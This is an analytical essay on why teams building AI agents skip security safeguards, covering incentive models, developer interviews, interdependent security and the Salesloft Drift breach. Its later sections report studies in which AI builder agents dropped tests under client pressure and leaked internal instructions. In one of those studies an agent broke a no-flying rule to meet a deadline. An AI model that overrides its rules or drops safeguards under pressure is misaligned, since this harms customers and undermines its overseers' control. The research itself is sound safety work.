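If the refund agent pays a stranger, the shop loses money, but the four people who built the agent lose none of their own. If the launch slips by a week, all four will have to explain why. A team in that position may skip a safeguard after thinking quite clearly about its own interests. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A safeguard has a certain cost, and the team pays it now.
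- The harm it prevents is unlikely and would come later.
- The team bears only part of that harm.
- Skipping the safeguard can therefore lower the team's expected cost (the size of each loss multiplied by its probability).

### The refund team's calculation

Suppose the team needs another week to tune the email guardrail, restrict the refund tool and replace the agent's administrator account. The delay costs $40,000, mainly because staff have to keep paying refunds by hand. The work would reduce the chance of an attacker using the agent to steal the shop's customer records during the agent's first year from 4% to 1%. Such a theft would cause $2 million of harm. These figures are illustrative.

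For everyone the theft would affect, the safeguards are worth

(4% − 1%) × $2,000,000 = $60,000

The team's budget would bear 30% of the loss, or $600,000, for repairs and lost sales. Customers, their banks and other departments would bear the rest. For the team, the safeguards are worth only

(4% − 1%) × $600,000 = $18,000

| | Team | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a week's delay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
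| Expected loss avoided | $18,000 | $60,000 |
| Net effect of keeping the safeguards | −$22,000 | +$20,000 |

By skipping the safeguards, the team saves $22,000 on average, while everyone together, including the team, loses $20,000.

Even safeguards that cut the chance of theft to zero would be worth only $24,000 to the team, too little to change its decision. Waiting would be worthwhile if the team bore more than two thirds of the loss, or if the work took three days instead of a week.

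The calculation also treats the safeguards as a package, but a team can adopt them separately. Suppose that replacing the administrator account costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of theft from 4% to 2.5%. That reduction is worth $9,000 to the team, so the team should make the change in its own interest. The remaining work would then cost $35,000 and save everyone combined $30,000, so skipping it would be reasonable even from the customers' point of view. A team that considers only whether to do the whole week of work will miss this option.

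### Users who ignore security advice

The idea that people can have good reasons to ignore security rules is older than AI agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied it to ordinary computer users, whom security experts often called lazy. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is below the harm it prevents:

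ΔCost < Δ*p* × *H*

Here Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of an attack, and *H* is the harm to a victim. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented every attack would save the average user six minutes a year, so following it should take no more than about one second a day.

Herley found that much real advice failed this test. He estimated that phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords on fake websites) cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. Banks usually refunded the victims. Only 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so the average user's loss was about 270 times smaller than the loss per victim, which is what warnings emphasize.

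Herley's users were right to ignore the advice because following it would have burdened users as a whole more than the attacks harmed them. The refund team's safeguards, by contrast, are worth the effort when everyone affected is counted, and skipping them benefits the team only because other people bear most of the loss. Herley makes the same point about users whose banks cover the damage, but those users mainly risk their own accounts, while the refund team is deciding for customers who don't know about the decision.

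Herley also suggests that users collectively judge the risks better than the experts who advise them. Millions of people had ignored password advice without obvious harm, which is some evidence about the risk. A team of four with one new agent has no comparable evidence.

### The compliance budget

A team's willingness to put effort into security can also run out. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying, as well as the effects they expected on the organisation. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold and then increasingly stop, so an organisation should budget their effort as it does money, using it where it matters most.

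This accounts for competition between safeguards, which the $40,000 calculation leaves out. Suppose the refund team will give 20 hours to security before Friday, and the company's compulsory training and forms take 12. The remaining eight hours aren't enough for a four-person threat-modelling session that takes 16 hours in total, even if it would do far more good than the forms. Seventeen interviews can't show where the threshold lies, or whether it works the same way for developers whose job includes security. The practical advice is still sound, and a company that wants threat models can start by reducing the number of compulsory forms.

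*Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, likewise found that many of their reasons for not complying came from a perceived conflict between security and productive work. People who break a rule may still care about its purpose. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that some employees who can't work with a rule devise their own substitute instead of simply ignoring it. The refund team would be doing this if it switched off the email guardrail but capped every refund at $100. A survey that covered only the guardrail would count the team as unprotected.

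### Where the premises are weak

The cost of a delay is uncertain because it depends on how the release date was set. The date may come from a contract with penalties, or a manager may have picked it because it was the end of the month, in which case missing it might cost very little. The calculation also compares a one-off delay with only one year of benefit. If the shop keeps the agent for three years and the risk stays the same, the safeguards are worth $54,000 to the team, more than the delay costs. Upkeep reduces that figure. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that controls needed further work after launch as new risks appeared, such as new prompt injections.

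The team is also guessing at the probabilities. If the true chances of theft are 12% without the safeguards and 3% with them, the safeguards are worth $54,000 to the team in the first year alone, and skipping them is a mistake even if the team counts only its own losses. If the chances are a third of the original estimates, the safeguards are worth $20,000 to everyone combined, and skipping them is right for the customers too. Few teams could tell these cases apart. Ten of the 35 IBM developers struggled to assess the risks of their agents, partly because they had no reliable examples to test against. One developer of a legal agent said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct".

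A team learns slowly about rare harm from running its agent after launch. Suppose the team thinks the agent's yearly chance of a theft is equally likely to be 4% or 1%. After a month without a theft, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to 49.9%. After a year without one, it is 49.2%, and it would take about 36 such years to bring it down to 25%. A developer who tells her manager that the agent has run for a month without trouble is therefore giving him almost no evidence about rare harm.

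The 30% share is also uncertain. Regulators, customers' lawyers and newspapers can make the shop bear more of the loss. A small company may bear less than its nominal share, because it can't lose more than it owns. If closing the shop would cost its owners $200,000, they bear at most a tenth of a $2 million loss. But owners who would be ruined may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

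### Launching now and adding the safeguards later

The strongest case for launching on Friday is that the team can add the safeguards afterwards. If it does so within a month, the extra risk costs everyone about $5,000 in total, a twelfth of $60,000. Delaying the launch would cost much more, $40,000, so postponing the safeguards would be best for the customers as well.

Of course, the team has to do the work. Let *q* be the probability that it does so within the month, and assume that otherwise it never does. Leaving aside the developers' time, postponing beats waiting for everyone together if

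*q* × $5,000 + (1 − *q*) × $60,000 < $40,000

This holds when *q* is above about 36%, so the promise doesn't have to be very reliable. Nobody appears to have measured how often teams keep such promises about AI safeguards.

The figure is likely to be low because the team moves on to its next project once the agent is live. If a week's delay to that project also costs $40,000, the same calculation will favour postponing the safeguards in November and again in December. Each postponement can be rational for the team, even though it never adds the safeguards as a result. A team that expects to have more time next month should check whether it has another release due then.

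### A rational choice, a biased one or an order

On Wednesday, a developer switches off the email guardrail. An observer can't tell from this whether she weighed the costs sensibly.

Her choice is rational, in the narrow sense used here, if it follows from reasonable estimates and serves the team's interests, even if it is unfair to the customers. It is biased if it rests on reasoning she would reject on reflection, such as treating a quiet month as proof of safety or giving too much weight to the most immediate downsides. One way to detect the second error is to ask the team in March whether it would accept a week's delay in June for these safeguards. If it agrees in March but refuses in June, and none of the figures have changed, the approaching deadline has probably distorted its judgement.

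The developer may also be following an order. If her manager told her to switch the guardrail off, the manager made that decision, and she weighed only the consequences of refusing. The manager's decision may itself have been rational or biased. Many such orders are probably indirect. If a manager fixes the deadline and the feature list but doesn't mention security, security is the only thing the developer can cut.

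Better figures can correct a team's choice to skip a safeguard if that choice is biased, but will only confirm it if it is rational. The refund team skips because its share of the loss is small, so telling it the exact share won't persuade it to wait.

### What 35 developers at IBM described

Lee and colleagues' interviews give the most detailed account of how developers of AI agents make these choices. Each developer came from a different product team and spoke for about an hour. They ranked five risks relevant to their product, then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls they had used. The researchers counted how many developers raised each obstacle. The last column of the table below relates the obstacles to the refund team's calculation.

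| Obstacle | Developers (of 35) | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 | Makes the safeguard more expensive, before and after launch |
| Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 | Shrinks the share of the harm that the team counts as its own |
| Lost agent performance | 12 | Adds a cost for as long as the safeguard runs |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Makes the team's time more valuable elsewhere |
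| Time pressure | 9 | Makes delay more expensive |

Developers mentioned engineering effort more than twice as often as time pressure. Agents were already complicated, and controls added more parts to maintain, including prompt templates, rules for tool access, and memory. Six developers also mentioned the extra computation that checks require.

Developers also complained that safeguards make the product perform worse, a problem that more time would not solve. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. Safeguards that wrongly block legitimate actions also make the product less useful. Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also relied on language models. A team can expect less benefit from adding a control that works inconsistently.

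Unclear ownership best matches the premise that the team bears only part of the harm. One team's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that the other team did not prioritise, so the first team had to look for workarounds. Another developer saw regulatory concerns as somebody else's job. Six people described conflicting priorities between teams.

Deadlines were therefore one cause among several, and the least mentioned of these five. The counts probably understate their importance, because they measure how many people raised an obstacle, not how much it mattered, and engineering work is a bigger obstacle when the date can't move. Lee and colleagues attribute the trade-offs to tight schedules and limited resources. But some of the time pressure had little to do with release dates. Developers also deferred safeguards because products and models were changing faster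 than they could evaluate new controls, which an extra week before launch wouldn't fix.

The reasons developers gave for acting on a risk also fit the calculation fairly well. Fourteen prioritised risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 risks that would put users off, 12 failures in live use and 11 breaches of regulations. In all these cases, much of the harm falls on the product. A developer whose agent answered credit card questions said mistakes were "not tolerable", because regulations applied and errors could cost users heavily.

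Developers tended to give risks with seemingly straightforward remedies lower priority than risks nobody fully understood how to fix. This finding doesn't fit the rational explanation, because a team weighing effort against benefit would do the easy, effective work first. Perhaps developers feel safe leaving an easy remedy because anyone could add it later. If so, the safeguards that teams postpone may include some that would reduce risk a lot for little effort.

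### Release pressure in a larger survey

Deadlines look more important in the Palo Alto Networks survey, where 39% of organisations said release pressure hindered fixes. Worries about slowing development came next at 35%, Help Net Security reports. Release pressure was the leading obstacle in every region except Latin America, where the main obstacle was that developers had too little ownership of security.

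The 39% is higher than the nine in 35 (26%) at IBM, but the two figures measure different things. The survey counts organisations rather than individual developers, and it asks about fixing known security flaws. Lee and colleagues asked about reducing the risks of agents, where a team may not know what to fix. Worry about slowing development also overlaps with release pressure, so the two answers could describe the same situation.

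Both sources suggest that deadlines contribute to the problem, but that much of it would remain without them. In the survey, organisations took an average of 18.4 days to deploy a fix after finding a flaw in their code. At that pace, a team that finds a flaw on Wednesday can't fix it before a Friday launch.

### Companies that stopped or waited

Many companies do give up speed for security. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports a survey by the security vendor Aikido in which 76% of organisations had to stop, restrict or roll back AI projects in the past year. The figure was 98% among teams that released software several times a day.

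The rollbacks are evidence that companies don't always put deadlines first, but they don't show that the companies had safeguards in place before launch, because the projects had already been released. Three quarters of respondents made significant changes to live systems at least weekly, while only two in ten checked security that often. The fastest teams may have had the most reversals because they skipped more checks, or because they had more releases to reverse.

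The survey weakens the premise that harm is unlikely, at least if reversals count as harm. Suppose that skipping the safeguards raises the refund team's chance of a $60,000 rollback from 10% to 60%. That adds $30,000 to the team's $18,000 share of the theft risk, so skipping has an expected cost of $48,000, more than the week's delay. A team that considers only the rare catastrophe may overlook a more common, less expensive failure that would change its decision.

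Other companies hold back AI-written code before anything goes wrong. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* describes a survey by the software company Flux. Almost every organisation used AI in development, but only about half ran AI-written code in production. Those that kept it out of production had invested more in code analysis and training. Flux's chief executive said that "teams with substantial tooling in place still choose not to ship".

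The survey did not ask why the companies waited. Some may have feared security problems or had too few people to review the code. Some may also have had no deadline at risk, so they lost little by waiting. Their behaviour fits the cost calculation, but nearly any behaviour would if a researcher could choose the costs afterwards. A proper test would compare similar teams that bear different shares of the loss, and see whether those with more to lose skip safeguards less often.

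### AI agents that build software

Developers increasingly have AI agents build other agents. An agent doing this work has no bonus at stake and no desire to finish before the weekend, so one might expect it to keep the safeguards that people skip.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which an AI system interviews a simulated client, builds an agent and tests it. For each of seven tasks, such as airline bookings or invoice checks, they ran one conversation in which the client applied scripted pressure. They could score 24 of the resulting cases.

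| What the client did | Cases in which the builder resisted |
|---|---|
| Criticised a design without giving a reason | 5 of 7 |
| Asked the builder to drop a safeguard | 4 of 6 |
| Casually added a requirement | 2 of 5 |
| Dismissed the need for testing | 0 of 6 |

In the last kind of case, the client might say "skip the eval set, if it runs, we'll trust it". To pass, the builder had to protect the testing and point out the risk of skipping it, which happened in none of the six cases. With a sample this small, a builder that passed 39% of the time would still fail all six about once in twenty attempts. The counts add up to 11 passes and 13 failures, but the paper's totals by task are 12 and 12, so one case must have been classified in two ways.

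The result shows builders giving way to a client who doesn't want tests, which is more like an order from a manager than a deadline. The benchmark also included an impatient client who pressed the builder to skip steps, but the paper gives no separate result for it. That part was also meant to measure whether the builder reported its work honestly, and a builder could pass by skipping a test and admitting it.

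In one failed banking task, after the client had asked for a safeguard to be removed, the agent revealed an internal instruction and the identifiers of internal documents, transferred a customer to a human without asking, and confirmed account details without checking who the customer was. The refund agent could also confirm account details without checking the customer's identity.

Keeping the tests would not have been enough. In the main experiment, where the client applied no such pressure, 86 of 132 builds got near-perfect scores on tests the builder had written, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that those tests were often too easy. The typical set had seven or eight cases, so a team that sees "all tests passed" should check how many there were.

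*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied time pressure more directly, though not in software development. It tested agents on travel, web, tool-use and medical tasks in which a strict rule conflicted with the goal. In one task, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". In a version without urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

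The main measure was the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. Under high pressure, it fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under pressure, in 69% of tasks instead of 61%, which suggests that breaking rules helped it finish. Gemini reached its goal less often, so this explanation fits it less well. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations first did not reduce the decline in rule-following, which was slightly larger with the review.

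Jiang and Tang combined urgency with tasks that were hard or impossible to complete within the rules, so we can't attribute the fall to deadlines alone. Both models are also well behind current ones. Still, the Tokyo example is worryingly similar to the refund team's Friday, because the agent treated a fixed rule as negotiable once following it meant missing the deadline.

In both studies, the pressure came from the task or from the person giving instructions, and neither shows an agent comparing its share of a loss with the cost of a delay. A team that gives its unfinished safeguards to a coding agent may therefore pass on its deadline pressure too. If the team writes that the launch is on Friday and the tests can wait, the agent may not object.

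## How separate rational choices leave everyone less secure

The refund team saved money by skipping its safeguards because customers, banks and other departments would bear most of the loss from a theft. Harm to outsiders is one way that sensible choices by separate teams can leave everyone less secure. A breach can also spread between connected teams, so protection is worth less to each team when the others have none. Standards can also slip within a single team as people skip steps without consequence. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another.

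### Harm that falls on outsiders

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system would not suffer if it failed.

One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The banks surely differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

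Anderson also repeats a point the economist Hal Varian made about attacks in 2000, when hackers took over many private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. A user might happily spend $100 to protect her own computer, but hardly $1 to stop someone using it against Amazon. An attacker could use an insecure AI agent against strangers in the same way. If someone took over the refund agent's mailbox and sent scam emails to a bank's customers, the shop might lose almost nothing. According to *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared such insecurity to air pollution. They proposed that computer owners trade vulnerability credits, as factories trade carbon credits.

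Customers can't easily punish careless vendors because they can't easily see which ones are careless. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a shop choosing between two support agents can see which one came out first and which writes better replies, but not which vendor did any threat modelling. A vendor that spends a month on security may therefore be unable to charge more for it.

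The same market can also create the deadline. Where the first product to attract many users tends to keep them, Anderson considers it "perfectly rational" to release early and fix the product later. A team that launches late there might lose the market, so it can't treat its release date as a manager's arbitrary choice.

When one party's choices harm others, the remedy is to move the cost to whoever can prevent the harm. Varian wanted network operators to pay for floods of traffic that started on their networks, so that the operators would press users to install protection or supply it themselves. Making the shop liable for its customers' losses would follow the same principle.

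### Risk that spreads between connected teams

A connected team can change the refund team's calculation more than a customer whose data the shop might lose, because the connected team's own choice about protection affects what protection is worth to everyone else. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this, starting with airlines. An airline that screens the bags its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and was transferred between planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

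Their version for computer networks suits AI agents better. Suppose the refund team's shop belongs to a group of ten shops whose agents exchange orders and customer messages, and each agent trusts whatever comes from the group. The figures are illustrative:

- An unprotected shop has a probability *p* = 0.10 of a breach each year that starts with its own incoming email.
- Each unprotected shop has a probability *q* = 0.08 of suffering such a breach and passing it on to any given other shop.
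- A breach costs the affected shop *L* = $500,000, and a second breach in the same year adds nothing.
- Protection costs *c* = $30,000 a year. It removes the risk from the shop's own email but does not stop an attack that arrives from the group.

Let *k* be the number of other shops without protection. A protected shop avoids a loss if none of them passes on an attack, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. An unprotected shop must also avoid a breach through its own email, so its probability is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*. The expected costs are therefore

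with protection: *c* + *L*[1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*]

without protection: *L*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*]

Subtracting one from the other shows that protection is cheaper when

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)^*k*

The right-hand side is what protection is worth to the shop. Protection would save an isolated shop *pL*, or $50,000. If none of the other nine shops protects itself, there is a 53% chance that an attack will still reach the shop through them, and it will lose $500,000 on top of the $30,000 it spent on protection. Protection helps only in the other 47% of cases, so it is worth about $23,600.

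| Other shops without protection | Value of protection | Expected cost with protection | Expected cost without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 | $30,300 | $226,800 | $227,100 |
| 7 | $27,900 | $251,100 | $249,000 |
| 9 | $23,600 | $293,900 | $287,500 |

If all ten shops protect themselves, each pays $30,000. If none does, each has an expected cost of about $287,500, nearly ten times as much. But if only one shop protects itself, it pays $30,000 to reduce its expected cost by $23,600. Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning that no shop gains by being the only one to change.

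### Why this is a coordination problem

Each manager in this example does best by doing what she expects most of the other shops to do. If she expects the other nine to protect themselves, she has no reason to skip protection, because skipping would raise her shop's expected cost from $30,000 to $50,000.

If protection cost $60,000, the shops would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each saves money by skipping protection whatever the others do. Skipping would cost a shop $50,000 instead of $60,000 if all the others protected themselves, and $287,500 instead of $323,900 if none did. Yet all ten would be far better off with universal protection than with none.

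A believable promise may therefore be enough when protection costs $30,000, but at $60,000 someone has to enforce it. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that would make a firm protect itself even if it expected nobody else to. For the shops, this is about $6,400 at the lower cost and $36,400 at the higher one. At the lower cost, the group could abolish the fine once everyone had complied. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about sprinklers and baggage checks, which nobody has a reason to remove once everyone has them.

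The group doesn't have to persuade all ten shops, either. If three commit to protecting themselves, each of the other seven has at most six unprotected neighbours, so protection pays, though only by about $300. Each shop that joins makes protection more worthwhile for the rest. Real firms have different costs and risks, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out conditions under which protection by some of these firms leads others to protect themselves too.

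An insurer could also solve the problem if it covered all ten shops. It could require each shop to protect itself, and $300,000 of spending would prevent nearly $2.9 million in expected claims. An insurer covering only one shop could reduce the premium by only $23,600 when that shop protected itself, because attacks from the other nine would continue. A trade association could instead have the shops disconnect any agent without an agreed guardrail, just as Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from carriers that don't screen them.

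### How far a breach has to spread

The example's result depends heavily on its numbers. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 8%, a high share of the breaches that begin in one shop, 80%, reach any given other shop. If only 20% did, protection would be worth at least $41,700, and every shop would buy it whatever the others did.

The problem is also smaller when breaches are rare. If *p* were 1% and 80% of breaches still spread, protection would be worth $5,000 when everyone else had it and $4,650 when nobody did. The shops' choices would depend on one another only if protection cost between those two amounts. With 100 connected shops, though, the lower amount would drop to about $2,260, and Kunreuther and Heal show that it approaches zero as the network grows. The model therefore matters most for large networks, or for smaller ones with frequent breaches.

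The damage also depends on whether an attack can be reused. A thief can use a stolen password or a successful prompt injection against every shop in the group, whereas a bomb in one bag can destroy only one plane, however many airlines join the network.

Kunreuther and Heal's example of fire in a block of flats suggests a different remedy, which is to limit how many others can put each party at risk. An insurance agent told Heal that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. A resident is therefore at risk from a few neighbours instead of the whole building, which makes her own sprinkler worth more. If each shop's agent could exchange messages with only four others, protection would be worth at least $35,800, and all ten shops would pay for it without any promise or fine. Scoped permissions narrow connections in this way, which limits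 the damage from a breach and gives other teams a better reason to keep their safeguards. A single team would miss the second benefit in its own calculation.

### Tokens stolen from a sales chatbot

In August 2025, attackers used Drift, an AI chatbot from the software company Salesloft, to reach the customer records of many companies. Companies put Drift on their websites, mainly for their sales teams, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without the user's password.

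Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that they later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The attackers targeted more than 700 Drift customers. Nearly 40 companies, over half of them security vendors, have publicly said they were affected.

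*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described the thefts for Google's threat intelligence group. From about 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials, and found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Because the attackers had valid tokens, they didn't need a flaw in the platform to reach the data.

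The internet company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the attackers used the token from its Drift connection to copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The text contained customers' contact details and whatever they had pasted into their messages, including 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own service. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious use of them. A chatbot that takes enquiries probably doesn't need to export every support case, so a narrower credential might have prevented much of this. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside tools the least access they need.

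Most of the known harm fell on people and companies outside Salesloft. Cloudflare had to investigate and apologise, and wrote that "we own the consequences" when its tools fail. Its customers had to replace any credentials they had shared with its support staff. At the security company Zscaler, the attackers obtained customers' names, phone numbers and business email addresses, along with the text of some support cases. Salesloft was harmed too, since Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. There are no figures for the losses in these accounts, so we can't say what share each party bore.

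The Salesloft breach fits Kunreuther and Heal's model in one respect, because weak security at one company exposed hundreds of others. In the model, however, companies in similar positions put one another at risk, while here the risk ran from a supplier to its customers. Better security at Cloudflare, one of those customers, would not have made security more worthwhile for Salesloft. The case is closer to one where a company's choices harm outsiders, and the remedy would be to make the supplier bear more of its customers' losses.

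The attackers may also have tried to use credentials stolen from one Drift customer against another. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its own customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare thinks they may have stolen the token from another Drift user.

Okta's experience contradicts the model's assumption that a firm can't protect itself from its neighbours. Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried to use its stolen token. *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta later reported in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that it had also escaped a similar attack, which began in October through Gainsight, another cloud application. Okta sells identity security software and was promoting an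 industry standard in its first account, but its explanation is specific, and Zscaler has since listed the lack of such address limits among its own lessons.

A control that blocks attacks from neighbours reverses the incentive, so a team that can buy one has no reason to wait for others to act. Kunreuther and Heal discuss vaccination, which protects people from infection by others and is therefore worth more when few others have it. Suppose one of the ten shops installed a filter that stopped every attack from the other nine. The filter would save that shop about $237,500 a year on average if none of the ten had any other protection, and nothing if the other nine were all protected.

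This restriction may be hard to set up or unavailable, though. Okta had to route all its employees' traffic through a network with fixed addresses, and it says many vendors don't offer the restriction. Its chief security officer told CyberScoop that setup can take days or weeks of testing but should take a few clicks.

Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security. It left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and the attackers used the token in the meantime. The delay had a reason and a planned end, so it resembled a recorded exception more than neglect. Salesloft had also passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, but, as in the used-car problem, a questionnaire gives a buyer only a limited view of a supplier's security.

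The Salesloft breach is good evidence of how far access can spread through an integration, and an AI agent that holds the same kind of token would create the same exposure. The breach doesn't show that anyone at Salesloft skipped a safeguard to meet a deadline. When CyberScoop published its article, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. The chatbot's AI model also seems to have played no part in the theft.

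### Standards that slip

A team can also become less secure when it is connected to no other team and bears all its own losses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made such damage seem more normal. On Vaughan's account, people mostly followed their procedures, but what they regarded as acceptable had changed. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

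That makes her explanation quite different from the refund team's calculation, in which the team knows what it is giving up. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures that can produce such a change. Managers try to reduce costs and workers try to reduce effort, and both tend to push the work towards the limit of what is safe. People notice costs and effort every day, but they may not discover the safety limit until they have crossed it. A deadline adds to the pressure temporarily, but the pressure to save money and effort would remain even with a later release date.

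The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes. He argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable although the model may not follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time they relax or drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015) made a similar case about software companies in general, using anecdotes from his career. Both arguments are plausible, but anecdotes and a comparison with the shuttle can't show how common the pattern is among teams that build agents.

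Suppose the refund team lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. After a month without problems, it raises the cap to $250, and after another, to $500. Each increase is small and seems supported by evidence. But after 300 refunds without a problem, the team can rule out only a failure rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence (0.99^300 ≈ 5%). Those refunds were also made under a lower cap, when an attacker had less to gain.

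### Telling slippage from an accepted risk

A $500 cap may also be a good decision. If the team had compared the costs at the start and chosen $500, the agent would have the same setting and the same risk. An inspector who saw the setting on only one day couldn't tell whether the team had chosen it this way, so the evidence has to come from the team's history.

A team that accepts a risk should have a limit it set in advance, a reason that still applies, and an event that would make it tighten the limit. When standards are slipping, the team instead changes the limit after exceeding it, and the only new reason is that nothing has gone wrong. Staff begin to log near misses as routine, and people who join later may never learn that the old limit existed.

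The refund team could track two numbers each month: the share of refunds above the original cap that nobody checked, and the number of wrong refunds that someone caught in time. If the unchecked share rises but the payment service has started rejecting unfamiliar cards, the risk has fallen and the team may be right to relax. If the share rises and nothing else has changed, standards are probably slipping. A rise in the number of wrong refunds caught would be stronger evidence of slipping standards if the team did not tighten its checks in response.

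Anthropic's usage data can't show whether heavy Claude Code users who rely on automatic approval have become less careful. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how often automatically approved actions caused harm as each user's habits changed.

Investigators who start from an accident can nearly always find that someone broke the rules beforehand. To show that this contributed to the accident, they would have to check whether similar teams that had no accident broke the rules just as often.

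The remedy for slipping standards is to set the limit and the conditions for changing it before launch, and to have someone outside the team review each change. The refund team could write down in advance that the cap returns to $100 after any wrongful payment. Larger penalties would probably help less. Before NASA lost a shuttle and its crew, it already had every reason to avoid an accident, but it had stopped seeing the damaged seals as a warning.

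### When the firm pays for its own mistake

There may be a simpler explanation: a firm that skips a worthwhile safeguard has usually misjudged its own interests, since it often suffers as a result. The shop loses money when its agent pays a stranger, and most firms in Aikido's survey had to stop, restrict or roll back AI projects. Anderson raised a version of this question when he wondered whether security managers know too little about threats to decide rationally.

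The objection is right about many cases. If the refund team's shop had no connection to the other nine, protection would cost it $30,000 and save it $50,000, so skipping it would simply be a mistake. With better information, such as a threat model, false-block rates from its own traffic and reports of incidents at similar firms, the shop would choose protection without any fine or agreement.

But a firm can pay for all its own losses and still face a coordination problem. In the ten-shop example, each shop bears the whole $500,000 when it suffers a breach, and every manager knows the exact probabilities. All ten can still rationally skip protection. Better figures wouldn't change their decisions, because protection isn't worth the price to a shop that buys it alone.

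Organisations that can pass losses on to others may also misjudge their own. Anderson writes that banks which could blame their customers for fraud became careless, until epidemics of fraud forced them to change. The banks would have had little reason to react if customers had borne all the losses, so they had probably underestimated the harm to themselves. A bank that seldom pays for fraud has little reason to measure it, and may not notice when the costs begin to reach it.

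The refund team's manager could find out which problem she has by asking two questions. She would first show the team the best available figures for its own losses and ask whether it still wanted to skip the safeguards. If the team changed its mind, it had misjudged the risk. If not, she would ask whether it would keep the safeguards if the other nine shops did the same. If it said yes, the shops need an agreement. If it still refused, it might be right that the safeguards cost more than they save. To check, she would add the customers' losses to the calculation. If that changed the answer, the shop would need to charge those losses to the team's budget.

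## Defaults that protect unless someone turns them off

A manager who wants her team to add a safeguard usually has to persuade them to spend time on it. If the refund tool comes with a limit set, the team has some protection from the first day and needs to spend time only if they want to remove the limit.

### Four ways to set a refund limit

Suppose the shop buys its refund tool from a vendor. The vendor can handle the limit in four ways.

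| Arrangement | What the vendor supplies | If the team does nothing before Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Off unless chosen (opt-in) | No limit, and a setting for adding one | The agent can refund any amount |
| On unless declined (opt-out default) | A $100 limit that the team can change or remove | The agent can refund up to $100 |
| Forced choice | A tool that won't start until the team enters a limit or types "none" | The agent can't pay refunds |
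| Impossible to decline | A fixed rule that no refund can exceed the original payment | The agent can refund up to the order total |

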